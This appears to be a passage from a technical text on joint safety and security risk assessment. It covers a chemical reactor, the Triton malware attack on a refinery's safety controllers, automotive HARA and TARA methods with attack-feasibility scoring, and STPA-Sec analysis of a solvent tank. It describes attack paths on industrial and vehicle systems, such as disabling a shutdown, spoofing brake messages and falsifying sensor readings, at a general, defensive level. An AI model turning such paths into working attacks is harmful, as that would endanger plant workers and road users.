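The committee's draft expresses these targets as a "security program rating", which combines the security level with a maturity level. In the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's scheme, maturity runs from ML 1, where staff improvise, to ML 4, where they measure and improve their procedures.

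The conduit between the control zone and the safety zone needs the most thought. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report from an industrial security company, compares several arrangements. Putting both systems on one network saves wiring and lets operators see safety data on their ordinary screens, but an intruder on that network can attack the safety controller directly. A "read-only" firewall lets the data out while blocking changes to the safety program. Engineers then have to walk to a workstation on the protected side to change the program, but it should need changing much less often than the control system does. A completely separate safety network is even more secure, but the plant may lose sensor readings that would help with ordinary control.

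For the reactor, the read-only firewall looks like the best compromise. In Chemical Processing's *Address Safety And Security In Tandem* (2019), Peter Sieber adds that virtual separation, in which two networks share the same physical equipment, does not meet IEC 61511's requirement for physical separation. If control and safety share a platform, engineers should manage anything on it that could impair a safety function as part of that function. Sieber says a SIL 2 function might then need SIL 3 components wherever the two systems overlap. He works for HIMA, which sells safety controllers and benefits when plants buy separate ones. However, Dragos, which doesn't make controllers, is just as wary of close integration.

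Once the zones are drawn, the safety team writes the first safety requirements. In the example, the safety controller must close the feed valve within five seconds when the pressure reaches 10 bar, and the function may fail at most 5 times in 1,000 demands. The pressure reading must reach the operators' screens, but no command may travel the other way. If the operators also wanted to reset the shutdown from the control room, commands would need a path into the safety zone, and both teams would have to revisit the zone drawing.

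### The detailed assessment and the merged requirements

The security team now works through each zone and conduit, using the hazards, safeguards and initial requirements from the safety team. It lists the threats and vulnerabilities, determines the consequences and estimates how likely each attack is to succeed without countermeasures. It then sets the target security level, compares the risk with what the company tolerates, and repeats the estimate with existing countermeasures. If the remaining risk is too high, the team adds countermeasures and estimates again.

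Suppose an intruder takes over the control engineers' workstation. The same access could let the intruder raise the pressure and suppress the alarm, so the team can no longer count the alarm as a layer. What happens next depends on the conduit:

- If the workstation cannot change the safety program, the shutdown and the relief valve still work as designed. Both fail in 0.005 × 0.01 of cases, so an attack that raises the pressure has 1 chance in 20,000 of rupturing the vessel.
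- If the workstation can change the program, the intruder may disable the shutdown as well. The relief valve is then the only layer left, and the chance is 1 in 100.

After an accidental controller failure, with all the layers independent, it is 1 in 200,000. (These are chances once an attack or failure has happened. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) also adds attack probabilities to the LOPA sheet for a similar reactor, which raises the harder problem of estimating them.)

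A higher SIL would not help in the second case, because the intruder can disable a shutdown that accepts new programs whether it is rated SIL 2 or SIL 3. The money would be better spent on separating the zones or on a layer without software, such as a pressure switch wired directly to the feed valve. Many safety controllers also have a physical key switch that a technician must turn to "program" before anyone can load new logic.

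Firewalls do little against someone who already works at the plant. StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine a disgruntled employee who wants a storage tank to overflow. With access to the instruments and knowledge of how they work, this employee could compromise both the control and the safety system fairly easily. The security team therefore also needs to cover locked cabinets and control of the keys. They also warn that nobody can show that an attack tree, a diagram of the ways an attack might succeed, is complete. The estimate of remaining risk depends on which attacks the team thinks of, so the team should say how uncertain the estimate is.

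Finally, the engineers merge the security requirements with the safety requirements. For the reactor, the merged document would add three requirements to the shutdown specification: the key stays in the "run" position except during approved changes, an alarm sounds in the control room whenever someone turns it, and the relief valve can handle full feed and no cooling at the same time. The relief valve requirement came from the security engineers' question in the HAZOP, even though the valve is purely mechanical. Sieber recommends that the teams also check whether the two sets of measures are compatible throughout the plant's life, and look for an external way to reduce the risk if they cannot resolve a conflict.

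If the remaining risk is above the tolerable level, the engineers go back to the definition of the system and repeat the sequence. If they cannot find an acceptable design, they return to the project's scope and policies. For example, a company's policy might give suppliers remote access to every controller. If no arrangement of zones makes that access acceptable for the safety controller, the managers have to change the policy.

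### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers installed malware on the safety system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Researchers call the malware Triton or Trisis, after the Triconex safety controllers it targeted. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the events from public reports.

By May 2017, the attackers had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. Around 29 May, they used stolen administrator credentials and a historian to reach an engineering workstation in the control system. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, this workstation was also connected to the Triconex controllers. On 2 June, the malware accidentally tripped one controller and the refinery stopped. Engineers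 from Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, blamed the shutdown on a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week.

The attackers kept their access for another two months. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers started a safety shutdown, and this time the plant was down for ten days. E&E News, which interviewed people close to the investigation, reports that the shutdown took only part of the complex offline. The control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant.

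The plant shut down because the attackers had made mistakes. A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results, so that it can remove a faulty one. On 4 August, the program code in the redundant processors failed a validation check, and the controllers brought the plant to a safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* describes a press event at which Schneider Electric stressed that the controller had reacted as intended. That is true but not very reassuring, because the controller would have had no disagreement to detect if the attackers had loaded the same working program into all three processors.

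The attackers seem to have wanted more than a shutdown. Tripwire quotes investigators at the security company FireEye, who pointed out that the attackers could have stopped the process with a simple command but instead tried several times to install working logic. The FBI attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute, and a US grand jury indicted one of the institute's employees in 2021. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment, which no court has tested, alleges that the conspirators designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal.

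It is less clear how close the plant came to disaster. The compromised controllers protected burners and sulphur recovery equipment, where a failure could cause an explosion or release toxic hydrogen sulphide. Idaho National Laboratory cites analysts who believe the attack could have killed people. But in 2017, Dragos analysts thought that causing physical damage would require detailed knowledge of the process, and that other layers of protection should limit the worst outcomes in most plants. Both views may be right. The published accounts don't establish which mechanical protections would have worked at Petro Rabigh if the attackers had disabled the safety controllers and then misused the control system.

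At Petro Rabigh, the assumption that the control system and the safety system were separate layers failed because the attackers had reached both. Using different vendors for the two systems had not kept them separate. Good hardware had not done so either, although Schneider Electric's *Tricon* lists the product line as certified for uses up to SIL 3. Petro Rabigh's situation corresponds to the second case in the reactor example, where the chance of a rupture is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 20,000.

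A joint assessment would probably have found the path from the control system's workstation to the safety controllers, since it would have appeared on the zone drawing. It might not have stopped staff from leaving the key switch in "program" during normal operation and the cabinets unlocked, which was the other main lapse. Dragos notes that arbitrary changes to the logic are not possible with the key in "run". Staff may not follow a written requirement to keep it there, so an alarm matters too. The FBI now recommends one on operators' stations whenever a safety controller is in program mode.

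The attack also raises the question of whether SL 3 is enough for the reactor's safety zone. Schneider Electric's director of cybersecurity described the attackers as having "unlimited resources", which puts them at SL 4. Dragos considered the attack hard to repeat elsewhere because every safety system is particular to its plant, so SL 3 may still be reasonable for a small reactor that no government has an interest in attacking. SL 3 would be hard to justify for a large refinery, especially since the US indictment alleges that the same group researched similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

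Analysts told E&E News that the June shutdown was a missed opportunity. The specialists who took the controller back to their laboratory were looking for a fault and found nothing very unusual. An unexplained trip of a safety controller should be a reason to call in the security team, even when no exchange between the teams is scheduled.

Some weeks after the August shutdown, the attackers broke into a file server to find out how the company had responded. The merged requirements from a joint assessment would be even more useful to them, because they list each layer of protection and its known weaknesses. The company should protect that document as carefully as the safety controller.

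## Assessing hazards and attacks together in a vehicle

A car maker may sell a million cars of one design, to owners who park them in the street and take them to any garage they like. An attack that works on one of these cars may work on all of them. The maker assesses the design for accidental faults with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262, and for attacks with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under ISO/SAE 21434.

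Automatic emergency braking is a good function for comparing the two. A radar and a camera detect obstacles, and a computer sends a braking request over the car's internal network to the brake controller. The problem to analyse is unintended hard braking, when the car brakes with nothing in front of it. The ratings in this example are invented.

### From the Jeep recall to UN Regulation 155

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile-phone connection while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway near St. Louis. From a house miles away, the researchers turned the radio to full volume, sprayed washer fluid over the windscreen and cut the transmission. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

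SAE International published J3061, a guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity, in January 2016. *A Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methods* (Macher, Armengaud et al., 2016) describes it as offering information and high-level principles. ISO and SAE began work on a joint standard the same year and published it in August 2021 as ISO/SAE 21434, which replaced J3061. The new standard contains requirements, but *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) points out that it covers what to do in a risk analysis but not how.

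UN Regulation 155 came into force in January 2021. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle to get a new vehicle type approved. The European Union has applied it to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use the UN approval system, so the regulation does not apply there. ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but complying with it is a good way to meet at least part of the regulation, according to a UN interpretation document cited in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023).

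### Rating the hazard

The safety team carries out the HARA early, before anyone has designed the hardware. The team lists the ways the function could go wrong and combines each with the driving situations where it would matter. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, a 2023 paper on driver assistance, lists two hazards for emergency braking: the car fails to stop before an obstacle, or it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Engineers cannot just make the system brake less readily, because that would reduce the second hazard but increase the first.

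The team rates each combination on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) summarises. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in that driving situation, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved could hardly avoid the harm.

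If no rating is zero, the sum of the three digits determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. With a lower sum, ordinary quality management is enough.

| Situation in which the car brakes hard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | ASIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town street at 30 km/h, car behind | S1 | E4 | C2 | 7 | A |
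| Motorway at 120 km/h, lorry close behind | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | C |
| Icy motorway bridge, lorry close behind | S3 | E1 | C3 | 7 | A |

The team turns these results into a safety goal, "the car must not brake hard without an obstacle", and gives it the highest ASIL in the table, which is C. For ASIL C, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous hardware failure in ten million hours. It also prescribes how thoroughly engineers must design, review and test the function.

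### Rating the attack

The security team starts from assets, which are things of value that an attacker could interfere with. In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's example of unintended braking, the asset is the communication with the brakes, and the property to protect is its integrity. The damage scenario is a high-speed collision after the car brakes fully for no reason. The threat scenario is that someone sends false messages to the brake controller.

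The team then looks for attack paths, the sequences of steps by which someone could do this. Suppose it finds two:

- **Remote path:** an attacker gets in through the phone connection, reprograms the computer that links it to the internal network, and sends braking requests from there.
- **Plug-in path:** a dishonest mechanic plugs a small transmitter into the diagnostic socket under the dashboard, to trigger later.

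The team rates the impact of the damage scenario on road users' safety, finances, use of the vehicle and privacy. Each of the four ratings is negligible, moderate, major or severe. A fatal collision, for example, is rated severe for safety.

Next comes attack feasibility, how easily someone could carry out each path. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods. In the most detailed one, the team scores the attacker's effort on five factors and adds up the points. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the values:

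| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Time needed | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

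A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If the format of the brake messages is already public, the two paths might score as follows:

remote: 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 23 (low)

plug-in: 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8 (high)

The team combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. The remote path therefore scores 3 and the plug-in path 5. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the most feasible one, so unintended braking scores 5. The maker might respond by having the brake controller authenticate every request and by blocking braking requests from the diagnostic socket.

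These numbers depend heavily on the choice of method. The simplest of the three bases feasibility only on where the attacker has to be, so any attack over a network is rated high and any attack that needs physical access is rated very low. The remote path would then get a 5 and the plug-in path a 2, which reverses their order. Both results comply with the standard. Breier and Hou show that the third method, based on a formula for scoring software vulnerabilities, also rates every physical attack as very low. Yet of the ten published attacks on car components they examined, seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic computation.

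The points method has its own weakness in that the risk value can change even if the car does not. Once someone publishes the remote attack, the next attacker may need only a week and ordinary proficiency, so the total falls from 23 to 4 and the risk value rises from 3 to 5. The rating also depends on the points chosen for each factor. EVITA, an earlier European research project, gave 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while ISO/SAE 21434 gives 17. With EVITA's value, the remote path would have scored 16 and been rated medium from the start. Breier and Hou found that one hardware attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to upset a chip, could get any of the four ratings depending on who attacks and what others have already published.

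Smart card certifiers rate the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Car makers would do well to do the same and design against people who repeat known attacks, since a car may stay on the road for fifteen years. Breier and Hou also recommend assuming that a chip can't resist hardware attacks until there is evidence that it can.

### Where the two analyses meet

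ISO/SAE 21434 takes its safety impact ratings from ISO 26262, so the safety and security teams can use the same judgement of how badly someone would be hurt. Most of the other results of each team's analysis have no direct counterpart in the other's.

| HARA | TARA | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous event | Damage scenario | Close for injuries, but the TARA also covers money, use of the vehicle and privacy |
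| Severity | Safety impact | Direct |
| Exposure | None | |
| Controllability | None | |
| None | Attack feasibility | |
| ASIL, A to D | Risk value, 1 to 5 | No conversion |

The lack of a conversion between ASILs and risk values is reasonable, as it is for SILs and security levels in a plant. The ASIL for unintended braking stays at C as long as the function and its uses stay the same, but the risk value may change as soon as someone presents an attack at a conference. Most makers would do better to compare the two lists of events directly than to estimate attack probabilities to put everything on one scale.

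*SaSeVAL* (2021), a method for testing safety-critical systems, includes such a cross-check. Safety experts compare the hazardous events in the finished HARA with the damage scenarios from the TARA. For the braking function, the security team might point out that an intruder on the internal network could also switch off the brake lights, giving the lorry driver less warning. The safety team would probably not have listed both faults together. The security team, in turn, would learn about the icy bridge.

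In 2019, engineers at Bosch proposed a different arrangement, in which the safety team finishes first and the security team derives its results from the HARA. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) adopts this arrangement. It saves work but can miss events that the safety team left out, as can starting from a finished HAZOP report in a plant. The cross-check is less likely to miss such events because the security team makes its own list before seeing the safety team's.

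*Towards Effective Safety and Cybersecurity Co-engineering in Critical Domains* (Babeshko, Illiashenko and Di Giandomenico, 2023) found no practical confirmation that joint safety and security work reduces effort or cost. It also notes that the standards mostly identify points where the two should be coordinated, without giving a detailed method. The better argument for the cross-check is that it finds events like the braking car with no brake lights.

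### An attacker can choose the driving situation

HARA's exposure rating makes sense for accidental faults. If a car spends one hour in 10,000 on an icy bridge with a lorry close behind, a fault that makes it brake at a random moment has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in that situation.

Like the intruder at the blade machine, an attacker can wait for the dangerous moment. A program on the internal network could read the car's speed, the outside temperature and the radar's distance measurements, and send the false braking request only when all three are dangerous. The chance that the braking happens in the worst place is then close to 1. If the safety team rated exposure as E4 to reflect this, the sum for the icy bridge would be

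3 + 4 + 3 = 10,

which is ASIL D instead of ASIL A. Someone who controls many cars need not even wait. Among 100,000 cars on the road, about ten would be in that situation at any moment.

The Jeep researchers had much of the information such an attacker would need. Greenberg reported that they could track a car's position and speed through the same connection. The Jeep he was driving lost power on a long overpass with no hard shoulder.

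Controllability ratings have a similar problem because they are based on drivers who can see the road and are free to react. An attacker can first spray the windscreen and turn up the radio, as Miller and Valasek did, so an event rated C2 for an accidental fault may be C3 in an attack.

Engineers may also feel pressure to lower the exposure rating further. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) reports a HARA in which some events reached ASIL C, mostly because the car would often be on a motorway or city road. It argues that a malfunction would seldom coincide with high speed in a city, and warns that unnecessarily high ratings add cost and complexity. This argument is reasonable for accidental malfunctions, but an attacker can cause a malfunction while the car is moving fast in a city.

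ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), avoids this error in its own calculation because it defines risk in terms of attack feasibility and impact, with no allowance for how common the driving situation is. The "window of opportunity" in its scoring table concerns access to the car, not exposure. The problem returns when the security team takes its damage scenarios from the HARA. If a good driver could usually recover on the icy bridge, the ratings would be S3, E1 and C2. These add up to 6, so a potentially fatal event would get no ASIL and might never reach the security team.

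The safety team should give the security team every event it considered, including those it dismissed as too rare. The security team should use the severity ratings, ignore the exposure ratings, and ask whether an attacker could make each event harder to control.

This does not mean that the brake controller needs ASIL D, because a higher ASIL would not stop an intruder, just as a higher SIL would not have protected the reactor's shutdown. Breier and Hou cite a demonstration that hardware attacks can disturb microcontrollers certified to ASIL D, even though these run the same program on two processors and compare the results. Authenticating the requests would do more good, as would a check in the brake controller that ignores a request for full braking unless the radar also reports an obstacle over a separate connection.

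Another solution is EVITA's method, in which analysts rate safety-related threats by severity, feasibility and controllability, but not exposure. They rate severity higher when an attack affects several vehicles, so a fatal attack scores 3 out of 4 if it affects one car and 4 if it affects many. HARA's severity scale has no extra level for multiple vehicles because analysts usually use HARA to assess a fault in one car.

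### SAHARA and later combined methods

Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, proposed a way of adding threats to the HARA six years before ISO/SAE 21434 existed. Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, set out its steps:

1. The safety team carries out an ordinary HARA, with ASILs and safety goals.
2. Analysts look for attacks using STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.
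3. They score each threat for the resources an attacker needs, the know-how required, and how critical the result would be.
4. They combine the three scores into a security level, which helps them decide how many countermeasures the threat deserves.
5. They pass every threat with a criticality above 2 to the safety team for further analysis.

An attacker using the plug-in transmitter needs cheap electronics and moderate know-how. A threat to life gets the top criticality score, 3, so it goes to the safety team. A threat that only reveals where the car has been would score lower and stay with the security team.

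SAHARA uses only a threat's criticality to decide whether to pass it to the safety team, so an attack that could kill someone is passed on even if it needs a laboratory and several experts. This is a good rule because the effort an attack needs can drop suddenly once the attack is published, while the possible injuries stay the same. But the threat then enters an analysis built on HARA, and if the safety team rates its exposure in the usual way, the rating again assumes that the event happens by chance. SAHARA's scores also omit the time an attack takes and the attacker's access to the car, both of which ISO/SAE 21434 includes.

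Chockalingam and colleagues compared seven combined methods and concluded that SAHARA identifies risks but does not analyse or evaluate them. According to *strideSEA* (2025), one group later adapted Microsoft's DREAD scheme to rank SAHARA's threats by risk. Agrawal, Achuthan and colleagues (2021) extended SAHARA further in *Threat/Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, merging hazards and attacks in a single framework that they tried on a rear-view camera.

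A car maker that has to satisfy assessors for both standards will probably need a separate HARA and TARA. It can still use SAHARA's fifth step to decide what the security team passes to the safety team.

### Assurance levels for security

An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must work on safety, but a TARA's risk value does not do this for security. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore has an annex on cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which set the rigour of the security work, such as how deeply engineers test and who reviews the results. A CAL does not measure how strong the protection is.

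In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2025) explains how a company assigns a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL). The security team sets a CAL for each cybersecurity goal based on the impact of an attack and where the attacker has to be to carry it out. Each requirement inherits the CAL of the goal it comes from, and engineers develop each component to the highest CAL among its requirements. If the brake controller also handles a less important function, engineers still develop it to the braking goal's CAL.

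*Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025) says the CAL should depend on stable factors and not directly on risk, which can change over time. A supplier then doesn't have to redo years of work when someone publishes an attack. But relying on the attacker's location brings back the bias towards rating physical attacks low. In the annex's example, a severe impact through physical access gets only CAL 2 out of 4, so a maker that had overlooked the remote path would develop the brake protection with less care.

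ISO and SAE have been expanding the idea since November 2022 in a publicly available specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475. The draft that Lightman described in June 2025 reduces the four levels to three, called basic, intermediate and advanced. At higher levels, the activities are stricter, engineers perform them more formally and in more depth, and the people who check them are more independent.

Wooderson proposes a table for the last of these, modelled on the one in ISO 26262. The table would extend the draft, which uses CALs to set how independently someone must review the decision to hold an assessment.

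| Level | Assessment | Who may carry it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASIL A | Not required | |
| ASIL B | Recommended | Someone other than the author of the work |
| ASIL C | Required | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
| ASIL D | Required | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and release authority |
| CAL 1 | Not required | |
| CAL 2 | Required | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
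| CAL 3 | Required | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and release authority |

ASIL D and CAL 3 call for the same independence, but they are not equivalent because they come from different ratings. For the braking function, the safety goal has ASIL C, and the security goal would probably have CAL 3, given the severe impact and the remote attack path. One person could assess both goals only if they were competent in both fields and met the stricter independence rule for CAL 3.

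PAS 8475 also introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the feasibility rating that an attack should have once the protection is in place. In Lightman's example, a customer is developing a system with a secure gateway that protects a supplier's component. The customer gives the supplier a target of TAF 1 for the component's communication path, which means that attacks on the path should have at most medium feasibility. The supplier can then choose its own protection, and the customer doesn't have to reveal the rest of the design.

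A component can meet its TAF and later miss it, because the rating the TAF depends on can change. A supplier might reach "medium" in 2027 and find the component rated "high" in 2029 because someone has published an attack method. The contract should therefore state which scoring method applies, who repeats the rating and who pays for an improvement. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), Wooderson expected TAF to appear only in an informative annex, which sets no requirements, so the specification would not settle these points.

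Wooderson also expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) lists a draft dated July 2026. In October, Breier and Hou described the specification as still under publication.

### Gaps in ISO/SAE 21434 and the second edition

Grimm and colleagues identified problems with the TARA through their own industry projects and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. Several of the problems arise because different companies build different parts of a car. The gateway's supplier and the brake controller's supplier may each carry out a TARA, and each may assume that the other authenticates the braking requests. Finding the mistake requires comparing the two analyses, but companies treat TARA results as sensitive, and Grimm and colleagues knew of no common format for exchanging them.

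UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessment current, but Grimm and colleagues found that ISO/SAE 21434 mentions updating threat scenarios only in a side note and doesn't explain when to revise the other results. They propose a continuous process in which software updates, newly found weaknesses and incidents can each lead to a revision of the TARA. If an incident reveals a new damage scenario, the security team adds it to the TARA and should also tell the safety team, since the HARA may lack the same event.

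Because the car industry has less experience with incident handling, ISO/SAE 21434 was compared with established guides from ordinary IT. The standard starts incident handling only as part of dealing with a known vulnerability. But if cars began braking on motorways for no apparent reason, the maker would need to contain the problem before knowing its cause, perhaps by cutting off the phone connection. The standard also uses "triage" to mean deciding whether information is relevant, and does not rank cases by urgency.

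The second edition may fix some of this. Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) presented the working group's decisions in December 2025. The scope and structure will stay the same. The group plans to add guidance for suppliers who have only partial information about the vehicle, at least two worked examples, and material on verification and validation from a separate report. These additions should help with the problems between suppliers. Krzeszewski's list of main changes does not include incident handling.

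The group expected to start development in 2026 and to need three years or more, so the new edition is unlikely before 2029. Until then, manufacturers will have to write their own rules for when to repeat a TARA, because UN Regulation 155 already requires them to keep it current.

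## Analysing control loops with STPA-Sec

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control, whereas a safety team's HARA starts from a function that goes wrong and a security team's TARA starts from an asset that someone might attack. Analysts draw the system as a set of loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and gets measurements back. They look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then work out why the controller might give them. STPA-Sec is the same analysis with deliberate causes included.

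Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, developed STPA. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended it to security.

### Accidents in which no part fails

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) contrast STAMP with the usual view of an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts and fragments hit someone. Engineers who take this view try to break the chain or make one of its links less likely, and they multiply the links' probabilities, as the safety team did in the reactor's LOPA. This approach works if each part behaves the same on its own as in the whole system, and if the parts affect each other only in simple, known ways.

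Accidents involving software often happen without any component failing. The Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal. Engineers knew about this effect, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The legs, sensors and software all worked as specified, but the software most probably treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

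Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft system, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so the rental cars would not start when the ferries arrived, and the whole ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks could be found.

In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system fail to enforce a constraint, such as "the engines must run until the lander is on the ground". Possible reasons include a broken part, missing requirements, and sound components that interact badly. Controllers can be people or organisations as well as software, so an analyst can include a plant's managers or its regulator in the same diagram.

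Every controller relies on a process model, its information about the state of whatever it controls. For a human operator, this is a mental model. If the process model is wrong, even a working controller will give the wrong command. An attacker who can falsify a measurement can therefore cause an accident without breaking anything.

### The procedure on a tank with one sensor

In this invented example, a tank can hold 10,000 litres of flammable solvent. A controller fills it through an inlet valve, which stays open while the controller sends an "open" command and springs shut when the command ends. A pump draws solvent from the bottom for production, and one sensor measures the level. The controller should stop filling at 9,000 litres. Solvent flows in at 500 litres a minute, so if none is flowing out, the tank overflows two minutes after it passes that limit.

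**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first ask the people with a stake in the system which losses they cannot accept. Here, these are injury from fire or fumes (L-1) and a halt in production (L-2). They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings:

- H-1: Solvent escapes from the tank. (L-1, L-2)
- H-2: The pump runs while the tank is empty. (L-2)

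"Sensor failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, so that reviewers can notice what is missing. The analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as "solvent must not escape from the tank". They also write constraints in case prevention fails, such as "if solvent escapes, staff must be able to detect and contain it".

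STPA assumes worst-case surroundings, which avoids the problem with exposure ratings in a HARA. For example, an analyst using STPA does not treat a spill as less serious because people rarely weld near the tank.

Next, the analysts draw the loop's control structure. The controller sends commands to the valve, the valve changes the level in the tank, and the sensor reports the level to the controller. An operator above the controller sets the 9,000-litre limit and watches the level on a screen.

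**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts go through each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For "open the inlet valve", they might find these:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The controller does not open the valve when the tank is nearly empty and the pump is running | H-2 |
| Given | The controller opens the valve when the tank is already full | H-1 |
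| Given too early, too late or out of order | The controller opens the valve before cleaners have closed the drain | H-1 |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | The controller keeps the valve open for more than two minutes after the level passes 9,000 litres | H-1 |

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each unsafe control action might occur, and for reasons why the valve might not follow a correct command. STPA and STPA-Sec differ only at this point. An analyst using STPA-Sec has the same losses, the same diagram and the same unsafe control actions, but adds deliberate causes to the scenarios. (Young and Leveson also call H-1 and H-2 "vulnerabilities", a broader use of the word than is usual in security.)

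Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security*, reproduce a general control loop with accidental and deliberate causes marked at each point. Applied to an inlet valve that stays open too long, it suggests scenarios like these:

| Part of the loop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Residue jams the float at 6,000 litres | Someone fits a sensor that always reports 6,000 litres |
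| Path from sensor to controller | A network fault delays readings by three minutes | An intruder floods the network to delay readings, or sends old ones |
| Controller's process model | After a restart, the controller uses the last level it stored | An intruder overwrites the stored level |
| Controller's program | A programmer enters the limit in the wrong unit | An intruder loads a program that ignores the limit |
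| Operator's input | The operator types 90,000 instead of 9,000 | An employee raises the limit on purpose |
| Path from controller to valve | A short circuit keeps the valve powered | An intruder sends "open" commands straight to the valve |
| Valve | Grit stops it closing | Someone wedges it open |

The analysts use the scenarios to write requirements. For example, they might require a second inlet valve and a float switch that cuts the valve's power at 9,500 litres, with no software or network connection. If the second valve works, it prevents the overflow in all seven rows, whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. It does not protect against the open drain, because a tank that drains as fast as it fills never reaches 9,500 litres. That scenario needs its own protection, such as a switch that blocks filling unless the drain is closed.

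Another requirement could have the controller stop filling if it gets no fresh reading for 30 seconds. Without it, a three-minute delay would let in 1,500 litres after the limit, overfilling the tank by 500 litres. The rule works equally well against a network fault and an intruder who floods the network, but not against an intruder who sends old readings with new time stamps.

### Does it matter who caused the disruption?

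Young and Leveson's central claim is that security engineers should control vulnerabilities before studying attackers. They argue that analysts know little about who might attack or why, and cannot change either, but can change the system's design. There are also far fewer dangerous system states than possible threats, so removing one such state can defeat many attacks, including attacks nobody has thought of. If a company instead designs its defences around one kind of attacker, it may choose the wrong kind.

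On this view, the source of a disruption makes no difference, even if it is an insider. This is true of the tank up to a point, because the float switch stops an overflow whether the operator mistyped the limit or an angry employee raised it. But an employee who knows about the switch can disconnect it first, which an intruder on the network cannot do. StJohn-Green and Wetherill's disgruntled employee, also an insider, had access to both the control system and the safety system. To find out whether the two valves are independent, the analysts have to consider what particular people know and can reach.

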